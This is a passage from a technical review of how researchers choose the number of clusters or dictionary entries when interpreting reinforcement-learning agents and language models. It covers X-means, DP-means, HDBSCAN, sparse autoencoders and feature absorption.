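Unlike K, the threshold has a natural unit. Topin and Veloso set it to the smallest difference in value between the best action and the second-best, which was 1 in their test task. Because the square root is at most ½, a feature must change the average value by more than twice the threshold to cause a split. In their task, the change must be more than 2 for a feature that half the states have, and more than 10 for one that 1% of states have. As in k-means, rare situations therefore tend to end up in larger groups.

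The test task was a simulated production line on which the agent had to make certain items before others. The number of possible states ranged from 32 to about a billion, but the number of groups grew more slowly than the number of items. Topin and Veloso also checked the order directly by using the graph to predict the agent's action several steps ahead. The predictions were consistently right when production was deterministic. When the agent lost items at random, accuracy fell steadily with each further step. Each group comes with a definition, such as "has items 2 and 3, so makes item 1". This works because every feature already has a name, unlike the 512 activations of an Atari agent.

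McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022), in *CAPS*, wanted a graph that people without technical knowledge could read. They use a decision tree that learns to separate up to 500 recorded steps from artificial points scattered evenly among them. Each branch that encloses mostly real data is a cluster, and cutting the tree at a lower or higher level gives more or fewer clusters. They choose the height $l$ that minimises

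$$\text{value error}(l)+\text{action entropy}(l)+\alpha\,|C_l|,$$

where $|C_l|$ is the number of clusters at that height. The value error compares a cluster's average value with the average value of the clusters that follow it, so it grows when the graph misrepresents what happens next. The action entropy is low when the agent nearly always takes the same action within a cluster. The last term charges a price $\alpha$ for every cluster.

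The penalty makes the trade-off explicit, but the three terms have different units. If a game's designer multiplied all rewards by 10, the agent's best policy would stay the same, but the value error would be 100 times larger and the formula could choose more clusters. A user who wanted a comparable level of detail would have to change $\alpha$.

In a user study, people with CAPS graphs correctly identified the agent's state and next action 80% of the time, against 10% with the next best method. This is weak evidence about the number of clusters, because CAPS also labels every node in plain language, by combining statements the user supplies in advance, such as "the car is moving fast". McCalmon and colleagues criticise Topin and Veloso's graphs for lacking such labels, so the labels could account for most of the gap.

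Other researchers skip the clustering and let the statements define the groups. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods of this kind, including one from 2022 that puts states in the same group if they satisfy the same statements. With five statements there can be at most 32 groups, and the level of detail depends on which statements the person thought to include.

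Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2022), in *Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction*, had a different purpose, which was to show how an agent's behaviour changes during training. They divide the state space into boxes and look at the moves between boxes. A division is good if a single move tells us a lot about which stage of training it came from. Their measure of this is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a form of mutual information, and for $m$ boxes they maximise

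$$\text{JSD}(m)-\alpha(m-1).$$

Each new border raises the JSD, but usually by less than the one before. The algorithm stops when the best remaining border would add no more than $\alpha$. In a maze with two walls, the first and third borders fell exactly along the walls, which the agent had gradually learned to get past. With $\alpha=0.05$, the algorithm divided the maze into 12 boxes.

A lunar-landing task with the same $\alpha$ also ended up with 12. This may be a coincidence, but Bewley and colleagues' own analysis suggests that $\alpha$ could explain it. In an idealised case with two policies that rarely leave a box, splitting one of $m$ boxes adds about $0.69/m$ to the JSD, so splitting stops near $m=0.69/\alpha$, or about 14, whatever the task. The real experiments compared hundreds of policies, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it suggests that $\alpha$ influenced the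 number at least as much as the task did.

The boxes are also narrower in scope than most clusters, since a behaviour that never changed during training would get no border of its own, however distinct it looked to a viewer. In the landing task, 8 of the 11 borders concerned sideways position or speed, because gravity kept the vertical motion much the same throughout training.

A recurrent policy has a memory, a list of numbers that it updates at every step. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) inserted a small network that compresses this memory into a code and reconstructs it, and a similar network for the observations. Each unit in the code can take only the values −1, 0 and 1 (*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, 2020). Eight such units would allow 6,561 codes, but an agent may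 use only a few of them. The codes in use and the moves between them form a finite-state machine, which can choose actions in place of the original network.

The user sets the size of the code rather than K, and the number of states depends on how many codes the agent visits. For Pong, Koul and colleagues obtained a machine with 3 memory states and 10 observations that played perfectly. This is stronger evidence than a high predictability score because it shows that three memory states are enough for perfect play, though it doesn't show that the states are easy to describe. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that such machines reveal features like cycles in a policy, but that the individual states and observations are hard to interpret.

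## Which algorithms find the number for themselves?

Some general clustering algorithms determine the number of clusters, K, without the user setting it. Like the graph methods in the previous section, they replace K with another setting, such as the strictness of a statistical test or the penalty for adding a cluster. They improve on choosing K by hand only if there is a reason to prefer one setting to another, or if most sensible settings give the same K.

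### Splitting clusters while a test approves

X-means, which Dan Pelleg and Andrew Moore published in 2000, starts with a few clusters and tries to split them:

1. Run k-means with the lowest K the user allows.
2. Inside each cluster, run k-means again with two centres.
3. Compare how well one centre and two centres describe the points in that cluster. If two score better, keep both.
4. Run k-means from the new set of centres and return to step 2. Stop when no split helps or when K reaches an upper limit.

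The score in step 3 is usually BIC, the Bayesian information criterion. For a model with $p$ fitted numbers and $n$ data points,

$$\text{BIC}=\log L-\frac p2\log n ,$$

where $L$ is the likelihood, the probability density that the model gives to the data. (Many textbooks multiply this by −2, so that lower is better.) X-means models each cluster as a round, bell-shaped cloud, and all clouds share one width. In $d$ dimensions, another cluster adds $d$ coordinates for its centre and one number for its share of the points, so the likelihood has to improve enough to pay for $d+1$ more numbers.

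BIC correctly finds one cluster in the evenly filled line, where the silhouette gave the wrong answer. Splitting the line down the middle makes each cluster half as wide, which doubles the density at each point. But each point has only a one-half probability of coming from its cluster, which cancels the doubling. The fit stays the same, so the penalty for the extra cluster gives the split a worse score.

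This result holds only when the line is the whole space, but agents' states usually end up on a two-dimensional map. A round cloud there has the same width in every direction, so halving that width multiplies the density by four instead of two. After the factor of one half, each point's likelihood still doubles. For 1,000 states, that adds 693 to the log-likelihood, against a penalty of about 10. X-means would therefore keep cutting a smooth path until the pieces were about as short as the path is thick, or until it reached the upper limit on K.

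G-means, by Greg Hamerly and Charles Elkan (2003), replaces BIC with a statistical test. After a trial split, it projects the cluster's points onto the line through the two new centres and tests whether they follow a bell curve. If the test rejects the bell curve, G-means keeps the split. The user sets the significance level, which is the probability of splitting a cluster whose projected points do follow a bell curve. Hamerly and Elkan used 0.0001.

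This setting has a clear meaning, but the test checks whether a cluster is bell-shaped, which isn't what a researcher wants to know. An evenly filled line isn't bell-shaped, and neither are its halves or quarters, so G-means keeps splitting it until the segments hold too few points for the test to detect the difference. By a rough calculation, that happens at about 150 points per segment. G-means would therefore split a recording of 120,000 states spread evenly along a line into 500 to 1,000 clusters, and a longer recording of the same behaviour into more.

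### What X-means found in an agent's training data

In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) used X-means on agents because it didn't require them to fix the number of clusters. The agents had learned only from recordings of earlier play (trajectories), and the researchers wanted to know which recordings had led an agent to a particular decision.

They turned each trajectory into one list of numbers by averaging the outputs of a sequence model, and clustered the lists. Then they retrained the agent once for each cluster, leaving out that cluster's trajectories. To explain a decision, they looked for the retrained agents whose action differed most from the original agent's. If several tied, they chose the cluster whose removal changed the training data least.

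| Environment | Trajectories | Length of pieces | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-world, a small maze with lava | 60 | whole trajectories | 10 |
| Seaquest | 717 | 30 steps | 8 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 25 steps | 10 |

Deshmukh and colleagues give the clusters labels such as "falling into the lava", "filling in oxygen" and "taking long forward strides". They chose the lengths of the pieces partly by how good the resulting clusters were, so preparing the data took some of the judgment that choosing K would have required.

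In this method, fragmentation can change the explanation. Suppose two clusters both contain trajectories in which the agent avoids lava. Removing one leaves the other in the training data, so the retrained agent still learns to avoid lava and chooses the same action. The method therefore attributes the action to neither cluster, although the agent would have behaved differently with both removed. Removing a mixed cluster, by contrast, takes away several behaviours at once, so we can't tell which one mattered.

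In grid-world, the method attributed decisions to only three of the ten clusters. The other seven may have been irrelevant, or some of them may have been duplicates of each other. Merging similar clusters and retraining would distinguish the two cases. Redundancy is quite possible, since the clusters averaged six trajectories each.

The Seaquest results are harder to interpret. Whichever cluster was missing, the retrained agent chose a different move from the original in 90% to 94% of cases. If all different moves count as equally distant, nearly every cluster is a candidate explanation for nearly every decision, and the tie-break mostly determines which one is chosen. An agent retrained on all the data with a new random seed might also disagree with the original very often. Without measuring that, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the missing cluster, so the results are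 weak evidence about whether eight was a good number.

Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) used the same 10, 8 and 10 clusters in their reproduction study, *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*. They could confirm that the clusters were meaningful in grid-world, but not in the other environments. They set the number to five by hand when they extended the method to Breakout and another Atari game, Q\*bert. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) also remarks that the clusters in this approach can be hard to interpret. X-means selected K automatically in the original study, but it didn't ensure that a person could describe the resulting clusters.

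### Paying for each new cluster

A mixture model treats every data point as a draw from one of several overlapping clouds, called components. In a Dirichlet process mixture, the number of components has no upper limit. Kulis and Jordan (2011), in *Revisiting k-means*, describe a simple way to fit one. A program visits the points in turn and reassigns each of them at random, with these weights:

- for an existing cluster, the number of other points in it times the density of its cloud at this point;
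- for a new cluster, a setting $\alpha$ times the average density at this point over all the places where a new cloud might lie.

Large clusters attract more points, while a point far from every cluster will probably start its own. After each pass, the program redraws the centres. It repeats this thousands of times, and the number of clusters can rise or fall along the way.

The concentration $\alpha$ takes the place of K. Before the data have any influence, the expected number of clusters among $n$ points is

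$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+i-1}.$$

With $\alpha=1$, this gives about 7 clusters for 500 states and 12 for 120,000. With $\alpha=5$, it gives about 51 for 120,000. The data can override these expectations, but few people have a reason to prefer an $\alpha$ of 1 to 5 for a submarine game. A common solution is to put a probability distribution on $\alpha$ and estimate it too.

Kulis and Jordan then derived a much simpler algorithm. They shrank the clouds toward single points and lowered $\alpha$ at a matching rate, until chance played no part in the assignments. What remains is DP-means. It works like k-means, starting from a single cluster, except that a point starts a new cluster if its squared distance to every centre is greater than a threshold $\lambda$. They proved that the algorithm never raises the quantity

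$$J+\lambda K,$$

where $J$ is the total squared distance from the points to their centres. A new cluster has to reduce the total by more than its price, $\lambda$. CAPS, from the previous section, charges a price per cluster in the same way.

For four points at 0, 1, 10 and 11, the lowest total squared distances to the cluster means are 101, 1, 0.5 and 0 with one, two, three and four clusters. If each cluster adds a penalty of $\lambda$, going from one cluster to two is worthwhile when $\lambda$ is below 100, because it reduces the total by 100. Adding a third or fourth cluster reduces the total by only 0.5 each time. Two clusters are therefore optimal for any $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 100.

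If the points are instead at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the totals are 5, 1, 0.5 and 0, and two clusters are optimal only for $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 4. The upper end of this range is 8 times the lower end, compared with 200 times for the points with the gap.

If a wide range of penalties for adding a cluster gives the same number of clusters, that is evidence of structure, because people who would choose very different penalties would still agree on the number. The ratio between the two ends of the range doesn't depend on the data's units, because rescaling the data multiplies both ends by the same factor.

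The ratio still needs a baseline, though. On the evenly filled line, where the total falls as $1/K^2$, two clusters are optimal over a range whose ends differ by a factor of 5.4. For three clusters the factor is 2.9. The 8 for the points at 0, 1, 2 and 3 is therefore unremarkable. The lower end of a range is how much the next centre would reduce the total, and the upper end is how much the last one reduced it, so a wide range corresponds to an elbow in the curve of totals. The ratio measures how sharp the elbow is, without the arbitrary axes that Schubert objected to.

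### How DP-means can miss the best answer

These ranges belong to the objective. The algorithm may do worse, because it looks at one point at a time. Here is what it does with the points 0, 1, 10 and 11, taken in that order:

| $\lambda$ | Best number of clusters | Number DP-means finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 to 20.25 | 2 | 2 |
| 20.25 to 30.25 | 2 | 3 |
| 30.25 to 100 | 2 | 1 |

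With $\lambda=50$, for example, the first centre is at 5.5, the mean of all four points. The largest squared distance from it is 30.25, which is less than $\lambda$, so no point starts a new cluster and the algorithm stops. The objective is then 101 + 50 = 151, while two clusters would lower it to 1 + 100 = 101.

With $\lambda=25$, the points at 0 and 11 each start a cluster, but the algorithm visits the point at 10 before the one at 11 and leaves it with the old centre, where it ends up alone. If the order were 0, 11, 1, 10, the algorithm would find two clusters instead of three. Kulis and Jordan point out that the order of the points affects the result. States in a recording of play are naturally ordered by time, so a researcher who uses DP-means should at least shuffle them and run the algorithm several times.

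Their experiments show the algorithm's speed more clearly than its ability to discover K. On data from three bell-shaped clouds, DP-means found three clusters in all 100 runs, each within eight passes. A Dirichlet process mixture whose settings they had tuned on labelled data took about 3,000 passes to reach three. But they set $\lambda$ by starting from the number of clusters they wanted and using the distances between far-apart points to find a suitable threshold. Their plot of K against $\lambda$ is better evidence, since it shows that the algorithm returns three clusters over a large interval of $\lambda$.

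For a fixed $\lambda$, the number of clusters also depends on the length of the recording. Suppose the agent visits each of the four positions 200 times instead of once. All the totals grow by a factor of 200, and the range of $\lambda$ that gives two clusters becomes 100 to 20,000. With $\lambda = 50$, the best solution now has four clusters, although the agent is only repeating the same behavior. When comparing a short recording with a long one, researchers should therefore raise $\lambda$ in proportion to the number of states.

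### Why more data does not settle the number

Jeffrey Miller and Matthew Harrison showed in 2013 that a Dirichlet process mixture with a fixed $\alpha$ can fail to find the true number of components, however much data it has. In their example, all the data come from a single bell curve, and the model uses bell curves of exactly the right width. As the number of points grows, the probability that the model assigns to there being only one cluster falls to 0 instead of rising to 1.

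The model's prior explains part of this. It always allows for another small cluster, and placing a tiny cluster inside a large one barely worsens the fit. The surplus clusters are often very small, so a researcher can list the clusters by size and disregard the smallest. This is risky on agent data, because touching the mushroom in Ninja would also produce a very small cluster.

The result holds for a fixed $\alpha$. Filippo Ascolani and colleagues (2023) showed that estimating $\alpha$ from the data can restore the right answer in some settings, including simple ones like Miller and Harrison's. That is no guarantee for a particular run. In Kulis and Jordan's example with three clouds, the version that estimated $\alpha$ did well after about 1,500 passes, but later drifted to more than three clusters. (This was one run on one data set, so it only illustrates the problem.)

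A more serious difficulty is that agents' behaviours don't produce bell-shaped clouds. In 2021, Diana Cai, Trevor Campbell and Tamara Broderick studied a related family of models, in which the number of components is finite but unknown. These models do find the true number if they assume exactly the right shape for the components, but if the shape is even slightly wrong, the probability they assign to any particular number goes to 0 as the data grow. A curved path of states, for example, takes several round clouds to cover, and with a longer recording the model can trace the curve more closely by adding more clouds. The extra clusters may describe the data better but make the agent harder to understand.

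### Keeping only the dense regions

All the methods so far give every state a cluster. HDBSCAN, which Ricardo Campello, Davoud Moulavi and Jörg Sander introduced in 2013, looks for crowded regions and can leave the states between them unassigned. It works like this:

1. For each point $a$, measure the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, $\text{core}(a)$. It is small in crowded regions and large in empty ones.
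2. Replace the distance between two points by $\max\{\text{core}(a),\text{core}(b),d(a,b)\}$, which moves isolated points away from everything else.
3. Link all points closer than some threshold, then lower the threshold gradually. The points break apart into smaller and smaller groups.
4. When a group breaks, count a piece as a cluster only if it has at least $m$ points. Treat the points in smaller pieces as having dropped out.
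5. From the resulting tree, keep the clusters that survive longest as the threshold falls, without keeping both a cluster and a smaller one inside it.

In HDBSCAN, the minimum cluster size, $m$, mostly determines the number of clusters, K. The number of neighbours, $k$, is a second setting, and larger values leave more points unassigned. HDBSCAN makes no assumption about cluster shape, so it can keep a long curved cluster whole.

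The eight points at 0, 1, 4, 5, 6, 7, 10 and 11 show how the minimum cluster size $m$ affects HDBSCAN's result. With $m=2$ (and $k=1$), the points split into three groups when the threshold falls below 3, and HDBSCAN keeps all three as clusters. With $m=3$, the outer pairs are too small to count, so only the middle four points remain as a group. Because no group splits into two pieces of at least three points each, the widely used Python version reports no clusters unless the user allows a single one.

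The minimum size $m$ is easier to choose than $\lambda$ or $\alpha$ because it is a number of recorded states. If a behaviour lasts about 6 steps and the agent performed it 20 times, it accounts for about 120 states, so $m$ can be no larger than that if the behaviour is to form its own cluster. As with $\lambda$, a longer recording needs a proportionally larger value.

On a smooth path, HDBSCAN finds clusters where the representation changes slowly and states pile up. States are sparse where it changes quickly, such as between walking and jumping, and they tend to stay unassigned. That may suit someone who wants a short list of clear-cut behaviours, but it is much less useful for understanding how the agent chooses between them. In HalfCheetah, for example, HDBSCAN might have discarded the take-off from which the robot entered either the short or the long cycle.

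Unassigned states also make results harder to compare. A clustering can look tidy if it omits half the recording, so reports should give the share of states left out alongside any score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared X-means and DBSCAN clusterings of trajectories. DBSCAN, an older relative of HDBSCAN, uses one distance threshold for the whole data set. The user has to choose that threshold, which is about as hard as choosing $\lambda$.

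### Merging clusters that have the same explanation

A researcher can start with too many clusters and merge those that turn out to mean the same thing, instead of trying to stop at the right number. This is appealing because, as in the earlier example with 80 states, relabelling can reunite a behaviour split across several clusters but can't separate behaviours mixed in one.

An early case is VINE, a tool for showing how a prediction model treats different groups of data. Britton (2019), in *VINE*, applied it to tables of house prices, bicycle rentals and diabetes patients, not to agents. For one feature at a time, such as temperature, VINE does the following:

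1. It draws a curve for each row of the table, showing how the model's prediction changes when only that feature changes.
2. It clusters the curves by their slopes.
3. It finds the single yes-or-no condition that best separates each cluster from the rest, such as "Weight > 3".
4. It merges two clusters if their conditions use the same feature and direction, and if their cut-off values differ by at most 5% of the feature's range.

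Britton added step 4 because he couldn't tell the ideal number of clusters in advance. In early versions, some features produced five or more distinct clusters, while others produced several with nearly the same condition. He noticed that the condition for a merged cluster was usually more accurate than the two earlier conditions were on average, as you would expect if the border between the two clusters had been arbitrary.

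This is the only one of the four approaches that works directly on the fragmentation that readers see, because it merges clusters when their descriptions coincide. But the 5% is still a setting, and it can produce awkward results. Suppose weights span a range of 10, and three clusters have the conditions Weight > 3, Weight > 3.4 and Weight > 3.8. Adjacent cut-offs differ by 4% of the range, but the first and third differ by 8%. Whether all three clusters merge depends on what the program does after merging the first pair.

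The language of the explanations has at least as much influence. If each explanation is a single condition, clusters that differ in a combination of features may receive the same explanation and be merged. For an agent playing Breakout, "digs a tunnel" would merge the three stages of tunnel-digging, while "digs a tunnel with the ball on the right" would keep them apart. Merging can't fix an initial clustering that is too coarse, so the starting number of clusters has to be high.

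### Seven strategies, of which five passed a test

Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, combined a Dirichlet process mixture with manual merging of clusters. They studied the Qwen2.5 family of language models solving mathematical problems, to find out whether the models had several strategies available and whether pointing a model to a neglected strategy would help it.

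The researchers collected many attempts at each problem and averaged the model's internal states over an early and a middle part of each answer. A Dirichlet process mixture sorted these representations into fine-grained components. The researchers then read typical correct solutions from the stable components and merged components whose solutions followed the same general procedure, which left seven candidate strategies.

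Next, they tested whether each candidate was something the model could do on request. They gave it problems under four conditions: without guidance, with example solutions from the candidate's clusters, with a short description of the strategy, and with a placebo instruction of similar length that named no strategy. They kept a candidate only if both the examples and the description moved new solutions into its clusters more often than the two controls. Five passed:

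- breaking a problem into steps;
- setting up equations;
- applying a formula;
- working backward from the answer;
- considering how the solution would change if a condition were different.

The short descriptions produced 88% of the shift that full examples did, and the placebo instructions produced hardly any. This is much stronger evidence that a cluster is meaningful than a description that sounds right, because the words people wrote for a cluster were enough to move the model back to it. The same families of strategies also appeared in models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

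However, the number five came from people merging the mixture's components and the test removing two of the results, not from the mixture itself. The test can reject a cluster that has no use as an instruction, but it has limited bearing on how finely to divide the strategies. If the researchers had kept separate strategies for setting up one equation and setting up several, a model might well have followed both instructions, and both would have passed. If they had merged two strategies into one, the broad description might also have passed, so the test can't easily show that one cluster should be two.

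Cui and colleagues could also measure whether the number mattered in practice. They used the strategies to guide the 7-billion-parameter model's attempts during further training, and compared the average scores of the trained models:

| Strategies used | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36.9 | 40.7 |
| 4 | 36.3 | 40.3 |
| 3 | 36.1 | 40.3 |
| 2 | 34.6 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 35.3 | 38.1 |

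Unlike in Jumper, performance here depends on the number of strategies, but only roughly. Three or more strategies did better than one or two, but the differences among three, four and five are small compared with the reported uncertainties, which are 0.3 to 0.8 points for most scores. The comparison removes strategies from a fixed list, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the researchers had divided the same solutions more finely or more coarsely.

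Cui and colleagues kept the fine components after merging them and defined each strategy as a set of components. They used the strategies to write instructions and the components to see which kinds of solution the model had not yet tried. The fine clustering was still useful for this second task, which did not require naming every cluster.

### Codebooks that change size during training

The algorithms above mostly run on representations that a network has already learned. A codebook is trained along with the network, so an adaptive version would have to add or remove entries while the representations are still changing. Zhang and colleagues suggested that K should adapt to the task but kept it fixed in each training run.

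Engineers already change codebooks during training, though for other purposes. Often, some entries attract no data and never move. Jukebox, a music-generating system that OpenAI published in 2020, moves an entry that falls out of use to the position of a randomly chosen recent data point. This keeps the whole codebook in use, which helps with compressing sound but could make an agent harder to interpret. If Jumper had nine behaviours and the codebook twelve entries, reviving the unused entries would force the network to split at least one behaviour across several entries.

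Removing idle entries would be more suitable. A user could set K high and drop every entry that receives less than, for example, 0.5% of the states. But redundancy rarely makes an entry idle, because two entries within one large behaviour will normally split its states and both stay in use. To remove redundant entries, the codebook would need a penalty for each entry, as in DP-means, or a rule for merging entries that lead the agent to act alike.

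An algorithm can also increase the number of reference points as it runs. Growing neural gas, which Bernd Fritzke introduced in 1995, regularly adds a point in the region where the errors have been largest and removes points that have lost all their links to neighbours. It keeps adding points until it reaches a maximum number or an acceptable error, which the user has to set.

DeepDPM, by Meitar Ronen, Shahaf Finder and Oren Freifeld (2022), combines a Dirichlet process mixture with a neural network. The network assigns each data point to a cluster and to one of two sub-clusters within it. From time to time, the algorithm proposes to split a cluster into its two sub-clusters or to merge two neighbouring clusters. It accepts each proposal with a probability that depends on how well the mixture model fits before and after the change. The network gains or loses output units to match, so the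 number of clusters, K, can rise or fall during training.

The user supplies a starting K, the concentration $\alpha$ and assumptions about the typical size and shape of a cluster. Ronen and colleagues tested the method on labelled images and news texts. It could also run on an agent's recorded representations, but its components are bell-shaped, so Cai and colleagues' warning about wrongly shaped components applies.

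There doesn't seem to be a published test of an adaptive codebook on a game-playing agent. Adapting a codebook during training would be harder than clustering a finished recording because the distances on the map change as the agent learns. A fixed $\lambda$ could therefore let the codebook add entries easily early in training but rarely later. Also, the policy in Zhang and colleagues' design uses the cluster index to choose its moves, so adding or removing an entry changes the policy's input while it is learning.

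Jumper would be a good place to try this, because results for 4, 8 and 12 clusters already exist. Some agents could start with 4 codebook entries and others with 12, all with the same penalty per entry. If both groups ended up with about the same number of entries, the starting K would have had little influence. The researchers would then have to repeat the test with several penalties, because a single penalty could fix the number at eight for every agent as surely as setting it by hand.

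## Does the same trade-off appear inside language models?

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, so a recorded text yields representations much as a recorded Atari game does. If the model is working through a problem or using a tool, the recording shows an agent at work. Before choosing K, researchers have to decide whether each point is a word, a sentence or a whole answer. Cui and colleagues averaged over long stretches of each answer and ended up with five strategies, whereas studies of single words have used as many as a thousand groups.

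### A thousand groups of words

The early work used BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words. Its representation of a word depends on the sentence, so "bank" gets different numbers beside "river" and beside "loan". *Visually Analyzing Contextualized Embeddings* (2020) ran k-means on such representations with K set to 50 in every experiment. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) set K to 1,000 for the same 12-layer version of BERT.

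Dalvi and colleagues took about 210,000 word occurrences from news sentences, built a tree of clusters with Ward's rule and cut it into 1,000 clusters, averaging 210 occurrences each. They wanted to avoid having many clusters with more than 1,000 occurrences or many with fewer than five different words. They tried the elbow and silhouette methods, but neither gave reliable results.

In a follow-up, *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022), Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, clustered word representations from seven models. The elbow curve fell without a bend, and increasing K produced many clusters of fewer than five words. The silhouette score was best at K = 10, which would put roughly 25,000 word occurrences in each cluster. They then tried every multiple of 200 from 200 to 1,600 and chose 1,000 as a balance between overly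 large and overly small clusters, while acknowledging that it might not be the best value.

Sajjad and colleagues couldn't use their main measure to choose K either. It counts a cluster as matching a linguistic category, such as "adjective", if at least 90% of the cluster's words belong to that category. Small clusters, such as one containing only "good" and "great", meet this threshold easily, so the share of matches rises as the clusters shrink, just as purity does. Instead, they repeated the analysis with 600 clusters and found largely the same trends across the layers, with word endings prominent in the lower layers and grammar in the higher ones. This supports their conclusions about layers, but it is only weak evidence of whether any particular cluster would still appear with a different K.

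The best evidence about whether the clusters are meaningful comes from human annotators. Three annotators looked at 279 of the 1,000 BERT clusters, chosen at random, and judged 243 of them (87%) meaningful. Dalvi and colleagues also asked whether a cluster would still be meaningful if it were merged with its sibling, the cluster next to it in the tree. The answer was yes for 142 of 187 pairs (76%). In one pair, one cluster held percentages and the other held sums of money, all written as decimals, so "decimal numbers" is a good label for the merged cluster.

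So most of these clusters meet the standard that Zhang and colleagues used for Jumper, that a person can describe each cluster, at two different levels of the tree. A slightly larger share meets it at the finer level, but the difference is too small to single out 1,000 as the right number of clusters. The share of clusters that match a part of speech also depends on how fine the tags are. About 30% matched when the tags were fine (singular noun, plural noun and so on), and 50% did when Dalvi and colleagues merged the tags into nine broad ones.

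Later researchers have tended to reuse the earlier number of clusters or replace it with another setting. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) follows Dalvi and colleagues' procedure unchanged. *To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024) compares k-means with a hierarchical method that stops merging at a distance threshold, so the number of clusters can vary with the data. The threshold then replaces K as the setting to choose, as λ does in DP-means.

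### How a dictionary generalises k-means

A word can belong to several groups at once. "Paris" is a city, a name, a capitalised word and something French, but a clustering has to put each occurrence in a single cluster. Sparse autoencoders drop this restriction, and they have become a popular tool for interpreting language models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a representation $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary:

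$$\hat x=b+\sum_{j=1}^{M} f_j\,d_j .$$

Here $d_1,\dots,d_M$ are the entries, each a list of numbers as long as $x$, and $b$ is a constant. The strengths $f_j$ are zero for most entries. The network's encoder computes the strengths from $x$. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$ plus a penalty for using many entries. In the TopK version, the network instead keeps the $s$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Researchers then look at the texts in which an entry is active and describe the entry in words, as they would a cluster. They usually call an entry and its meaning a feature.

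K-means is the special case in which exactly one entry is active, its strength is always 1 and $b$ is zero. The reconstruction is then just $d_j$, so with the best entry for every point, the total squared error is the k-means total with $K=M$. The encoder can find the nearest entry too, because

$$\lVert x-d_j\rVert^2=\lVert x\rVert^2-2\left(x\cdot d_j-\tfrac12\lVert d_j\rVert^2\right).$$

The nearest entry has the largest value in brackets. That value is a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$ plus a constant, which is what an encoder computes. If we let the strength vary, an entry stands for a direction instead of a point. If we also let more than one entry be active, the groups can overlap.

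The dictionary size $M$ inherits K's main problem. An extra entry can stay unused, so a larger dictionary never has to reconstruct worse. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019:

| Entries | Squared error | Change from previous size | Average number active |
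|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | | 35 |
| 1,536 | 2.22 | −18% | 40 |
| 3,072 | 1.89 | −15% | 42 |
| 6,144 | 1.63 | −14% | 44 |
| 12,288 | 1.46 | −10% | 44 |
| 24,576 | 1.33 | −9% | 43 |
| 49,152 | 1.21 | −9% | 42 |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | −6% | 44 |

Each doubling helps a little less than the one before or about as much, and nothing marks a natural place to stop. (Some of the early improvement may come from the extra active entries.)

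### Splitting and absorption in large dictionaries

In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic observed that one entry in a small dictionary could correspond to several in a larger one. They called this feature splitting. In an example that Leask and colleagues repeat, a small dictionary had one entry for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters, and a larger dictionary had three separate entries for letters, digits and encoded text within base64.

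This is like going from 8 clusters to 12, and again a split may or may not be useful. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two entries for words beginning with L in a dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 model, one for the capital letter and one for the lowercase letter. They don't consider this a problem, because both entries are easy to recognise and some readers will want the distinction.

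They also detect splits by training a simple classifier to recognise words beginning with L from the single best entry, then from the best two, and so on. For L, adding the second entry improved the classifier considerably, which indicates that the feature is spread over both. Like completeness, this method needs labels, but it works even when several entries are active on the same word.

A second, more troublesome effect is that an entry can be inactive on words it seems to cover. Another Gemma 2 dictionary had an entry that was active on most words beginning with S and appeared to be a clean "starts with S" feature. It was not active on "short", although the model can spell the word. Instead, a separate entry for "short" was active. That entry pointed about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main entry did, but it was about five times as strong, so it contributed a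 similar amount in that direction.

To check that this contribution mattered, Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" entry, and the model's preference for S as the first letter dropped sharply. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the entry first, switching it off had no significant effect. They call this feature absorption, because the specific entry has absorbed part of the general one.

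A small artificial example shows why it happens. Chanin and colleagues generated synthetic data from four features in separate directions and trained a dictionary with four entries. When the features occurred independently, each got its own entry. They then made feature 1, present in 5% of the data, occur only with feature 0, present in 25%. Entry 1 now stood for both features combined, and entry 0 was inactive whenever feature 1 was present, which was a fifth of the time it should have been active.

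Training leads to this solution because it has a lower sparsity penalty. If both features are present with strength 1 and each has its own entry, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A single entry along their sum reproduces the data equally well with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. Choosing the right size didn't prevent this, since the dictionary had exactly as many entries as there were features. Similarly, the uneven clustering of 80 states had the right K but the wrong borders. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds that others had published, and concluded that adjusting a dictionary's size or sparsity can't fully remove it.

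In a clustering, the missing word would be expected, because "short" can't be in both its own cluster and the "starts with S" cluster. A dictionary is attractive because the general entry and the specific one can both be active, so a reader who sees that the general entry is inactive will conclude that the feature is absent. For someone monitoring an agent, the general entry might be "deceives the user" and the absorbed case one particular kind of deception.

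### Merging in small dictionaries

A dictionary that is too small can mix features, and correlation between the features determines how. Suppose that A and B are features with directions $a$ and $b$, and that there is room for only one entry. Let the entry be active, with strength 1, whenever A is present. The direction that minimises the squared error is the average representation when A is present minus the average when it is absent:

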